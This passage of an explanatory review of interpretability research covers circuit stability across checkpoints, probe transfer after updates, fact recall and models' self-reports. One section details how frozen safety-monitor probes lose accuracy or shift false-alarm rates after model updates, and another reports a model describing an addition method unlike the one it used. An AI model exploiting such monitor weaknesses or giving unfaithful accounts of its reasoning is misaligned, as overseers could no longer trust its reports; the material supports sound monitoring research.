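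A new attention head can take over an old head's function without any change in the algorithm, and possibly without any change in how the network encodes the information. Replaced components are therefore weak evidence of redescription.

### How much of the final circuit exists early on?

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, in three models with about a billion active weights each. Two of them, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers. The third, OLMoE, is divided into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Xu tested up to ten checkpoints of each model on sequences of random tokens with a repeated pair. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the right earlier token at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions.

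Checkpoints at 10–40 billion tokens already contained at least 67% of the heads in the final induction circuit. For OLMo and OLMoE, these checkpoints come at around 1% of training or less, so a researcher could find most of the final heads long before training ends. But this figure is recall, so it doesn't account for early heads that later drop out.

Suppose an early checkpoint has five induction heads and the finished model has three, two of which were among the five. Recall, the share of the finished model's induction heads that were already present at the early checkpoint, is 2/3, or 67%. *Jaccard overlap*, the number of heads the two checkpoints share divided by the number of distinct heads across both, is 2/6, or 33%. Xu found Jaccard overlaps of about this size.

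| Model | Tokens until 67% recall | Share of training | Tokens until 100% recall | Overlap between first and final circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 2.0% | 80 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion | 0.3% | 3,048 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 41 billion | 0.8% | 1,677 billion | 0.29 |

The percentages are imprecise because the final circuits have only three or four heads. The overlap is low in OLMo because heads joined the circuit, though none left. In OLMoE, it is low because the two strongest early heads weakened. Early in training they attended to the right token more than 150 times as strongly as to other positions, but by the end they did so at most 3 times as strongly.

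A head that loses the induction pattern may still contribute to induction. Pythia's three dropouts became *attention sinks*, heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Disabling them when the circuit first formed lowered accuracy on the random sequences by 10.2 percentage points, but disabling them at the end of training made no difference. One of OLMoE's dropouts instead learned to attend to the previous appearance of the current token, which induction depends on finding. Disabling this head at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, from a baseline of only about 4–5%. A third kind of head had never shown the induction pattern, yet disabling it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

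A list of heads that show a certain attention pattern at one checkpoint can include heads that will soon stop mattering and leave out heads that already matter. Xu had only one training run of each model, so another run might lose different heads. Unlike the induction heads, heads that became attention sinks stayed sinks in all three models.

### A leftover of early training

Findings can also mislead when the component does persist. Some units in image classifiers respond mainly to one class. They looked like a promising way to understand these networks because each seemed to have a simple meaning. As Biderman and colleagues recount, Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that such selectivity harmed performance. Ranadive and colleagues explained this in 2023 by showing that the selective units were left over from early training.

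The unit's history suggests that the network doesn't use it to recognise the class it responds to, though anyone who looked only at the finished network could reasonably assume that it does. For the retention criterion, this means that class-selective units aren't a usable copy of earlier knowledge just because they survive.

Biderman and colleagues argue that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of description if other neurons detect them at other checkpoints. That seems right for a general theory of how models work. It is less helpful to someone who wants to edit or monitor a particular model, because they need to identify the exact components involved and do so again after each update.

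### Finding two circuits in the same model

Before concluding that a circuit has changed, a researcher has to know how much two people's measurements of it in the same model would differ. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied this in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. Circuit discovery requires many decisions, including how to disable a component, which corrupted sentences to compare with, how to score the result and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale took the options for each decision from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

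Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% of their connections or less, even though all the circuits came from the same model. Mahale also turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the work happens and how widely it is spread. The statements from two analyses differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of analyses, was that the work is spread widely, mostly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that the work happens in a few components in the late layers.

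These figures exaggerate the problem for someone comparing checkpoints with a single method, because many of the disagreements come from differences in circuit size. Of the usable circuits, 2,492 had 10 connections and 2,067 had 10,000. Even if a large circuit contains all of a small one, they share only 10 of 10,000 connections, an overlap of 0.1%. About 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the discovered circuits carry some information, though less than one would hope.

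The remaining disagreement goes beyond how one mechanism is described. Mahale ran the circuits on individual examples and found that, after accounting for overall accuracy, any two circuits were hardly more likely than chance to get the same examples right. The study covers one small model and one task, so the figures may well differ elsewhere.

Tigges and colleagues used the same method at every checkpoint, so most of the variation Mahale found doesn't apply to their results. But they let the circuit's size vary so that it would reach 80% of the model's performance, and a change in size lowers the overlap by itself. Some of the fluctuation they found between nearby checkpoints could therefore be measurement error. Their evidence about single heads is more reliable, because they also measured what each head did. Xu's evidence for the strongest dropouts is more reliable still. When Xu scored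 Pythia's heads on a randomly chosen position instead of the correct one, 99% of scores were below about 2 at every checkpoint tested, so a fall from 165 to 3 is much too large to be noise of that kind.

The inputs also have to match across checkpoints. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) compared the circuits that one unchanged model, Gemma 2 2B, used for addition problems of different lengths, and found roughly five families. The model used connections differently for problems with a longer first number than for problems with a longer second number. If someone tested one checkpoint on short sums and a later one on long sums, the circuit would seem to have changed during training.

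One way to reduce the noise is to keep only the components that turn up repeatedly. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) leave out a random selection of the examples, run circuit discovery on the rest, and repeat this many times. They accept a component if it is in the circuit in more than a share τ of the runs, reject it if it is absent in more than that share, and otherwise make no decision. If each example has a probability *p* of being left out, their decisions are guaranteed, with high confidence, to stay the same after up to

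*r* = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln *p*⌋

additions, deletions or substitutions in the original set of examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. If *p* is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, for example, *r* is 5. If *p* is only 0.5, *r* is 0 and there is no guarantee, so the method has to leave out most of the examples each time. On GPT-2, the circuits it produced had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

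The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not the other decisions that Mahale varied or changes to the model's weights. Researchers could still apply the method separately to two checkpoints. If it accepts a head at one and rejects it at the other, the head's role has probably changed. We learn very little about a head if the method makes no decision on it at either checkpoint.

### When the training objective changes

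Fine-tuning often leaves circuits largely intact. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Prakash and colleagues examined how a model tracks which object has which property. They found that the same components did the same job after fine-tuning, but more strongly.

A more drastic update gives a different result. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two models that developers had converted from next-word prediction to *masked diffusion*. A masked diffusion model fills in missing words in a text over several rounds, using the words on both sides. The two models were Dream, converted from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA, converted from LLaMA-2-7B.

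Kong and colleagues compared the 1,000 most important connections before and after conversion, using only examples that both versions got right. Two of the tasks, choosing the right name and choosing a later year, can be done from the preceding words. The other two depend on the whole answer or on later text. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling it has to supply a missing phrase. The table shows the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of connections and the average layer of the important components.

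| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of the old computation on tasks that suit next-word prediction, and reorganises it more on other tasks. The layer averages support this, since the computation for Countdown and infilling moved to much earlier layers in both models. The overlaps support it less well, because in Dream infilling kept a slightly larger share of its connections than the name task did, even though infilling depends on text that comes later.

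The shared connections mattered a great deal to Dream's accuracy on names, even though the overlap was only 0.193. Disabling them reduced that accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling an equal number of connections that the two versions didn't share left it at about 92%. Counting shared connections can therefore understate how similar two circuits are.

Capability also changed, with accuracy on Countdown rising from 23.6% in Qwen to 47.7% in Dream and accuracy on names falling from 95.6% to 90.2%. This large-scale reorganisation came from a new objective that the developers imposed, whereas redescription should come from within the network.

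### Using an old probe on a new model

An old probe can fail even when the network's outputs stay the same, as the earlier example of a rotated code showed. Researchers have now measured how often something like this happens, because companies and auditors want to use probes as monitors that flag harmful requests and would rather not train new ones for every release.

Most of these studies report the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by training the base model on a stronger model's written reasoning. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of questions in which harmless requests use alarming words, such as how to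 kill a Python process.

The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17–35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Geometry explains much of this. If a direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the old direction keeps a share cos θ of the separation between the two groups, which is still 82% at 35 degrees. The share was zero in the earlier example, where the code turned by 90 degrees. These updates didn't produce such a turn, although a space with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for one.

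The probes may also have relied partly on the prompts' wording. On a second set of prompts, they flagged 29–42% of requests that sound harmful but aren't. The words of a prompt are the same for every model, so a probe that relies on them could carry over well even if the model's representation of harm had changed.

Other probes have fared worse. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four properties on two chat models after 12 kinds of update. After quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, the probes' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. The cases overlap heavily, since they reuse the same two models and four sets of prompts, but the contrast is large.

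The results also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a large drop 57% of the time, and probes for harmful requests had one 36% of the time. The most stable probe, which Duan trained on XSTest, had one only 8% of the time. Tsatsos used the same prompts, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. If a probe stays stable on one set of prompts, that is weak evidence that a probe for something else will too.

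Duan recovered most of the lost performance by training new probes on the updated models. The information was usually still there, but encoded in a way that the old probe could no longer decode well. We would expect this from representational drift, though Duan didn't test whether the models could do anything new with the changed code. Duan also used unlabeled examples to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which repaired all 111 failed cases on which it was tried.

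Retraining a probe doesn't always recover so much. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving coding problems. The old probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The score also fell, to 0.792, when a new probe was trained at each checkpoint, so retraining recovered only about half the loss. According to the study, these results don't show how much of the change was rotation and how much was lost information.

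Whether a probe works at later checkpoints also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes during pretraining to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One type, trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. Another fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. These results suggest that some probes rely on parts of the model's representation that change less. The paper makes a stronger claim, that the link between a model's activations and its correctness is an "invariant property" of the architecture, but the second probe's decline makes that hard to accept.

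Researchers can also build a probe to tolerate certain changes. A *relative representation* describes each input by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of reference texts. If all the activations rotate together, these similarities stay the same. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that probes using relative representations, with one shared set of reference texts, held up better than standard probes after both quantisation and fine-tuning.

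### The right ranking with the wrong threshold

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a monitor still works, because a monitor also depends on a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and the threshold is set so that 1% of them trigger an alarm. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, about 9% of harmless prompts will trigger it. The AUC won't change, because raising all the scores equally, including those of harmful prompts, keeps them in the same order.

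Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a model often changes a frozen probe's false-alarm rate substantially while barely changing its AUC. In 18 comparisons between public models and their successors, the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another comparison, between two versions of the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct, the false-alarm rate fell by more than 90%, and the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

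Eight of the ten rises came from the first nine comparisons, which were mostly between a base model and its chat version. Only two came from the other nine, which were between successive chat models or stages of post-training. The first round of post-training may shift the code more than later updates do. But Shire and Kim also changed the prompt format between the two groups, and they caution against attributing the difference to the kind of update.

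### Autoencoders and steering

Sparse autoencoders often transfer from a base model to its chat version, but not always. The usual test replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's ability to predict text remains. In 2024 results from Kissane and colleagues, reported by Tsatsos, an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of that ability in the chat version, almost as much as the 99.01% from one trained on the chat version itself. On a small Gemma model, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

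A feature's meaning may change between checkpoints even when an autoencoder still reconstructs the activations well. In a 2026 study that Tsatsos also describes, Galichin and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on base models were 7–8% worse at reconstructing the activations of chat models from three families. The features were still relevant in the chat models but activated in different patterns. A label such as "apology", based on what activates a feature in the base model, could therefore be wrong for the chat model.

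Steering with an old direction is a harder test than reading with one. To steer a model, researchers add a direction to its activations and see whether its behaviour changes, for example whether it refuses more often. A probe needs only some remaining separation along the old direction, while steering also requires later layers to respond to a push along it. If the relevant direction has turned by 35 degrees, a push of length 1 along the old one amounts to a push of 0.82 along the new one and 0.57 at right angles to it, and the right-angle part could have side effects. Tsatsos tested only reading. The closest evidence on steering comes from Stecher and colleagues, who harmed finished Pythia models by restoring early feature directions. They used a much earlier checkpoint than a typical fine-tuning study would, so their result shows that directions can go out of date, but not how quickly.

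### What to check again after an update

The most useful first step is to repeat the original analysis on the old checkpoint with a new sample of prompts and the same settings. This shows how much the result varies when the model hasn't changed. A difference between checkpoints means little unless it is clearly larger than this variation.

The next step depends on the finding. Duan recommends testing probes again after any fine-tuning, and the check on thresholds comes from Shire and Kim. The other entries in the table are inferences from the experiments described here.

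| Finding | What to check after an update |
|---|---|
| The model can do a task | Accuracy on the original examples and on harder variants |
| It uses a certain algorithm | The effect of disabling each step, since accuracy alone can't show which algorithm is in use |
| Certain components carry it out | All components, not only the old ones, followed by disabling both the old and the new candidates |
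| A probe detects a property | The AUC on stored labelled examples, then the rate of false alarms at the threshold in use |
| An autoencoder's features have certain meanings | Reconstruction on the new model, then the texts that activate each feature that matters |
| A direction steers behaviour | The behaviour itself, compared with the effect of a random direction of the same length |

Some of these checks take little work. A probe's false-alarm rate can be restored by running a saved set of harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. This needed no new labels and returned the rate to its target in all nine of the first group of updates that Shire and Kim tested. Across the layers of the models in that group, a check based only on the AUC caught only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. An estimate from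 the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores caught 91.8%, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other cases.

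## Does what a network has learned become available to the network itself?

The access criterion requires that a network's other processes be able to use what it has learned. At Karmiloff-Smith's highest level, the network would also put that knowledge into words. Researchers can test this more easily with facts and habits stored in a model's weights than with reports about its current activations, because they can choose exactly what the model learns and in what form.

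### Facts stored in a fixed order

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a short biography with six facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained transformers on the biographies, fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. This resembles the access test suggested earlier, in which a researcher trains a new process on an existing representation.

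When each person had only one biography and the facts always came in the same order, the models could complete the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Rewording and reordering the biographies greatly improved their answers. The last column shows how often a probe could identify the employer from the activations just after the person's name.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly | Employer identified by probe |
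|---|---|---|
| One wording, one fixed order | 9.7% | About 2% |
| Five wordings, one fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| One wording, five orders | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% | 99.9% |

With a single fixed biography, the probe succeeded only at the word right before the employer, after the text had already given the birth date, the university and the other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that the model had linked each fact to the facts before it rather than to the person. A question that contains only a name doesn't include those earlier facts. Karmiloff-Smith's beginner at the piano, who can play the piece only from the start, has a similar problem.

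Even after being trained on the fixed biographies 1,350 times, a larger model still did very badly on the questions, although on Karmiloff-Smith's account such a long period of success should have set off recoding.

Including the questions about half of the people in training from the start did help. Accuracy on the other half then reached 86.6%, even with one fixed biography per person. So the questions made the facts accessible if the model trained on them while it was learning the biographies, but not if it trained on them after mastering the text. This is the reverse of the order that the timing criterion requires. Varied biographies probably work in a similar way. If the employer sometimes comes first, the model has to predict it from the name alone, so minimising the ordinary training error favours an accessible code from the start.

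Even training on varied biographies didn't make every part of a fact usable. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could give someone's full birth date, such as "October 2, 1996", yet did poorly when asked for the year alone. Another model could name everyone's birth month but failed to classify the month as even or odd, despite 25,000 training examples. It succeeded if it wrote the month down first. Writing the month turns the stored fact into text in the prompt, so the knowledge becomes available only because the model runs the old procedure and then uses its output as input.

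### Facts that don't work backwards

The best-known failure of this kind is the *reversal curse*. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who composed a piece called *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training text put the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name 0.1% of the time. The training data included 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order, which is presumably why the variety didn't help as it had with the biographies.

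Models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so their grasp of logic wasn't the problem. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise traces the failure to word order in training rather than a poor understanding of inverse relations. GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

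Researchers soon found ways to reduce the reversal curse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) greatly improved models' answers to reversed questions by training them on text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the fine-tuning data in a different way and raised a one-billion-weight model's accuracy on such questions from near zero to 50%.

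A model that passes the test after such a remedy might have one representation of the fact that works in both directions, or it might have learned the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for evidence of either in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, using two kinds of training in which a model has to fill in hidden words. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, models trained one way reached 86.4% accuracy and models trained the other way reached 45.0%. But if training never hid the name, accuracy fell to zero. The models evidently needed practice at producing the name from the description, so they weren't reversing a fact they had learned in one direction.

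The activations for a fact and its reverse also suggested two separate entries. They were far apart, and a linear probe detected no consistent step from one to the other. This evidence is weaker because Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations at the point where the model was about to answer, and the two answers were different words. Those activations would probably differ even if both answers came from one shared representation earlier in the network.

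### Where more recent models stand

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as *known* if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third without written reasoning, and 11–12% with it.

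Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded in at least one of two attempts, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. These definitions don't affect the comparison between directions. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text and 74% when it was reversed. Reasoning narrowed that difference from 9 points to 2. The reversal curse is therefore much milder for real facts in recent models than for invented facts in GPT-3, though this may be partly because many real facts appear on the web in both orders.

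When the questions were multiple choice, reversed ones were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble retrieving it. But the models may instead be checking each option in the direction they learned. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, the model only has to recall where Oasis first played. Written reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model list candidates and test them.

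Calderon and colleagues found that when models built for reasoning had encoded a fact but couldn't recall it directly, reasoning recovered it 40–65% of the time, compared with 5–20% for facts they hadn't encoded. So the models had stored the knowledge but needed extra steps to reach it. On Karmiloff-Smith's account, by contrast, a child who has recoded a skill no longer has to run through the whole procedure to use part of it.

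### Rules that no example states

Other models can state a fact that none of their training examples contained. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances from well-known cities to hidden cities, which were given names like "City 50337". The well-known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. The researchers then asked the models to name the hidden city, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning allowed. Across five hidden cities, the models gave the right name 56% of the time.

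In another experiment, models were trained on only the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions. They could write many of the simpler functions as Python code, but were less successful with more complicated ones. They could also work out the input from the output, though they had been trained only in the opposite order. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse didn't apply because the models could already invert a function such as *x* + 14, whereas they had learned nothing else that connected an invented composer with an invented piece.

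The fine-tuned models might have memorized individual examples and worked out the rule only when questioned. To test this, the researchers put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt of a model without the fine-tuning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and essentially failed on the hidden cities. A model that can't infer a city from examples in its prompt is unlikely to infer it from memorized ones, so the fine-tuned models had probably learned the city's identity during training. The comparison isn't quite equal, though, because fine-tuning used thousands of examples.

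This is better access than the biographies gave. A model trained only to output distances could name the city, its country and a typical local food. But the model may never have had an implicit version of this knowledge to recode. It had a rich representation of Paris before the experiment began, and linking "City 50337" to that representation would be an efficient way to predict distances. The explicit knowledge could then have produced the skill, instead of the other way round. Researchers could test a series of checkpoints to see whether the model predicted distances accurately before it could name the city.

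### Habits that nobody described to the model

A model's habits are closer to the knowledge in a child's procedures. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky bets, without describing it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) found that models could report their new tendencies fairly accurately after this kind of fine-tuning.

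In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. One model learned to take risky bets and another to write insecure code. Others learned to steer a conversation until the user said a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that matched the training.

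They wanted to know how small a change to the model would be enough. In the smallest fine-tune, they kept the original weights *W* of one layer and added an update of the form

*h* = *Wx* + α*b*(*a* · *x*),

where *x* is the layer's input, *a* and *b* are lists of trainable numbers and α sets the strength. Since *a* · *x* is a single number, the update can only push the activations along one direction, *b*. They also tried steering the original model with a single vector, which they fitted to examples of the behaviour.

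| Habit | Large fine-tune | Smallest fine-tune | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky bets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Bozoukov and colleagues don't give scores for the models before fine-tuning. But when they used the risky-bets vector on the questions about code, or the code vector on the questions about risky bets, only 10–22% of answers fitted, so the models are unlikely to have scored as high without fine-tuning. The two vectors were also almost at right angles, which suggests that the models hadn't learned a general way to describe themselves.

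A model could arrive at a correct self-description in at least three ways. It might have formed a new, explicit code for its habit, as redescription requires. It might run the old procedure internally and base its description on the output, which would fit Abrahamsen's account of a new process using an old representation. Or fine-tuning might have taught it an association that makes certain words more likely both when it acts and when someone asks about the subject.

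The results with steering vectors are most consistent with an association. A vector that points towards risk in general would make a model choose risky bets and also answer "risk" when asked which it prefers. The answer would be true, but it wouldn't be based on any information about the model's own choices.

### When the behaviour changes

An association might also explain the result of a more recent experiment. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use arbitrary words, from a list of 50, as the first or second word of its replies. They then asked the model what its first or second word would be. It could predict the new words, although its training had included no questions of this kind. They explain this as the model reusing the word it had learned to associate with each question. The question may have triggered the word without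 any self-knowledge, especially because they limited the model's answers to the 50 words. They could have tested this by asking for something unrelated and checking whether the same word came up.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports results that are harder to explain in this way. Models were asked about properties of answers they hadn't given. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Models were bad at this at first, but training on 30,000 such questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B, which had been trained on examples of GPT-4o's behaviour, predicted GPT-4o correctly only 36.6% of the time. Llama also predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it, with 48.5% accuracy compared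 with 31.8%.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. They tested it on prompts outside the new training data that it now answered differently. Its predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so its self-knowledge partly followed the change. A memorised link between particular prompts and words can't explain this, because the model hadn't been trained on the new answers to those prompts.

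Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the property it needs, though they didn't look inside a model to check. Two of their other results support the idea. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it simulates its answers, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time and "e" 30%. After training, Llama's predictions came much closer to this pattern, although it was trained on only the most likely answer to each prompt. Models also failed to predict properties of answers too long to simulate before producing the first word, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.

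Models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour disappeared where simulation wasn't needed. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer when someone asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour slightly better, at 76.5%.

More recent models seem to need less training to predict themselves. Naphade and colleagues tested models from several companies without fine-tuning them for the task and found that they were generally better at predicting their own behaviour than other models were at predicting it. Simulation could explain much of this too, and it would give a model access to its procedure's output without making the procedure's parts explicit.

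### Reporting the reasons for a choice

Plunkett and colleagues asked for something that the model can't read off a single simulated answer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two flats, which differed in five respects such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight *w*ᵢ between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and chose the option with the higher total,

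*w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + … + *w*₅*o*₅,

where *oᵢ* is the option's value on attribute *i*. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

Afterwards the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, and compared the answers with weights estimated from the models' choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the same models before fine-tuning, it was 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about flats can't explain the result.

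A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for a little under 30% of the variation in the weights. Even so, simulation is a poor explanation for the reports. One choice shows only which option has the higher total, and the researchers needed 50 choices per character to estimate the weights. A model would have to simulate many choices at once and do the statistics before it wrote a number.

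The researchers also trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Allen-Zhu and Li used the same design for their biographies, where it mostly failed if the text had a fixed order. Here 50 examples were enough for a large improvement, so the information about the other characters must already have been in a form that the models could learn to report. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they had not acquired through fine-tuning.

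This experiment comes closest to the access that redescription requires, since the model gave a numerical description of a tendency it had learned from choices. But an association could still explain that description. The updates that made the model choose low ceilings for Macbeth might also have made it more likely to describe him as disliking high ones. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting.

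To separate the explanations, a researcher could disable the components that make the model choose low ceilings for Macbeth, then ask again how much ceiling height matters to him. If the reported weight moved towards zero, the report would depend on the same components as the choice. If it stayed the same, the model would have a separate description of the preference. That description might still have formed while the model was learning to choose, as an association would, so the researcher would also have to test earlier checkpoints to see whether accurate reports appeared only afterwards.

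## Can a model report its own internal states, and when in training does it start to?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked whether a model's written reasoning describes the steps it took or is sometimes only a convincing story about them. A model's account of its own steps can be wrong even for simple addition. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of its features estimate the rough size of the sum, while others work in parallel like a lookup table, matching a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. Together they produce 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

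The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because gradient descent strengthened circuits that produced right answers. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the circuits. So although the model can explain addition, its own way of adding seems to stay at the implicit level.

Reports about trained habits, such as choosing risky bets, describe tendencies that persist as long as the weights stay the same. Reports about current activations are harder to check, because researchers have to know what state the model is in. Naphade and colleagues left reports of this second kind out of their benchmark, which tests what models know about their own behaviour, such as what they will write or which prompt led to a given reply. Researchers can address this difficulty by creating the internal state themselves and then asking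 the model about it.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with a method called *concept injection*. For the concept of bread, it works as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record one layer's activations just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The result, *v*, is a direction that represents bread.
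3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials.
4. Add the direction to the same layer's activations, from just before the question until the end of the reply. The new activations are *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
5. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. Run the same conversation without the injection as a control.

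Nothing in the new conversation mentions bread, so a model that reliably names it must be getting the information from its activations.

Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials, so its true false-positive rate is probably below 3%. In one of the odder failures, with the concept of the ocean injected, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

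That reply shows why *detection* (noticing that something has happened) has to be separated from *identification* (naming the concept). Adding a direction for the ocean makes a model more likely to write about the ocean whatever the question, so it may name the concept without introspection. Detection is harder to explain without introspection because the direction represents the ocean, not the fact that a researcher has injected something.

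To test whether the injection simply makes the model more likely to say "yes", Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in "yes". Another prompt tested whether the model claims to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the concept. It invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

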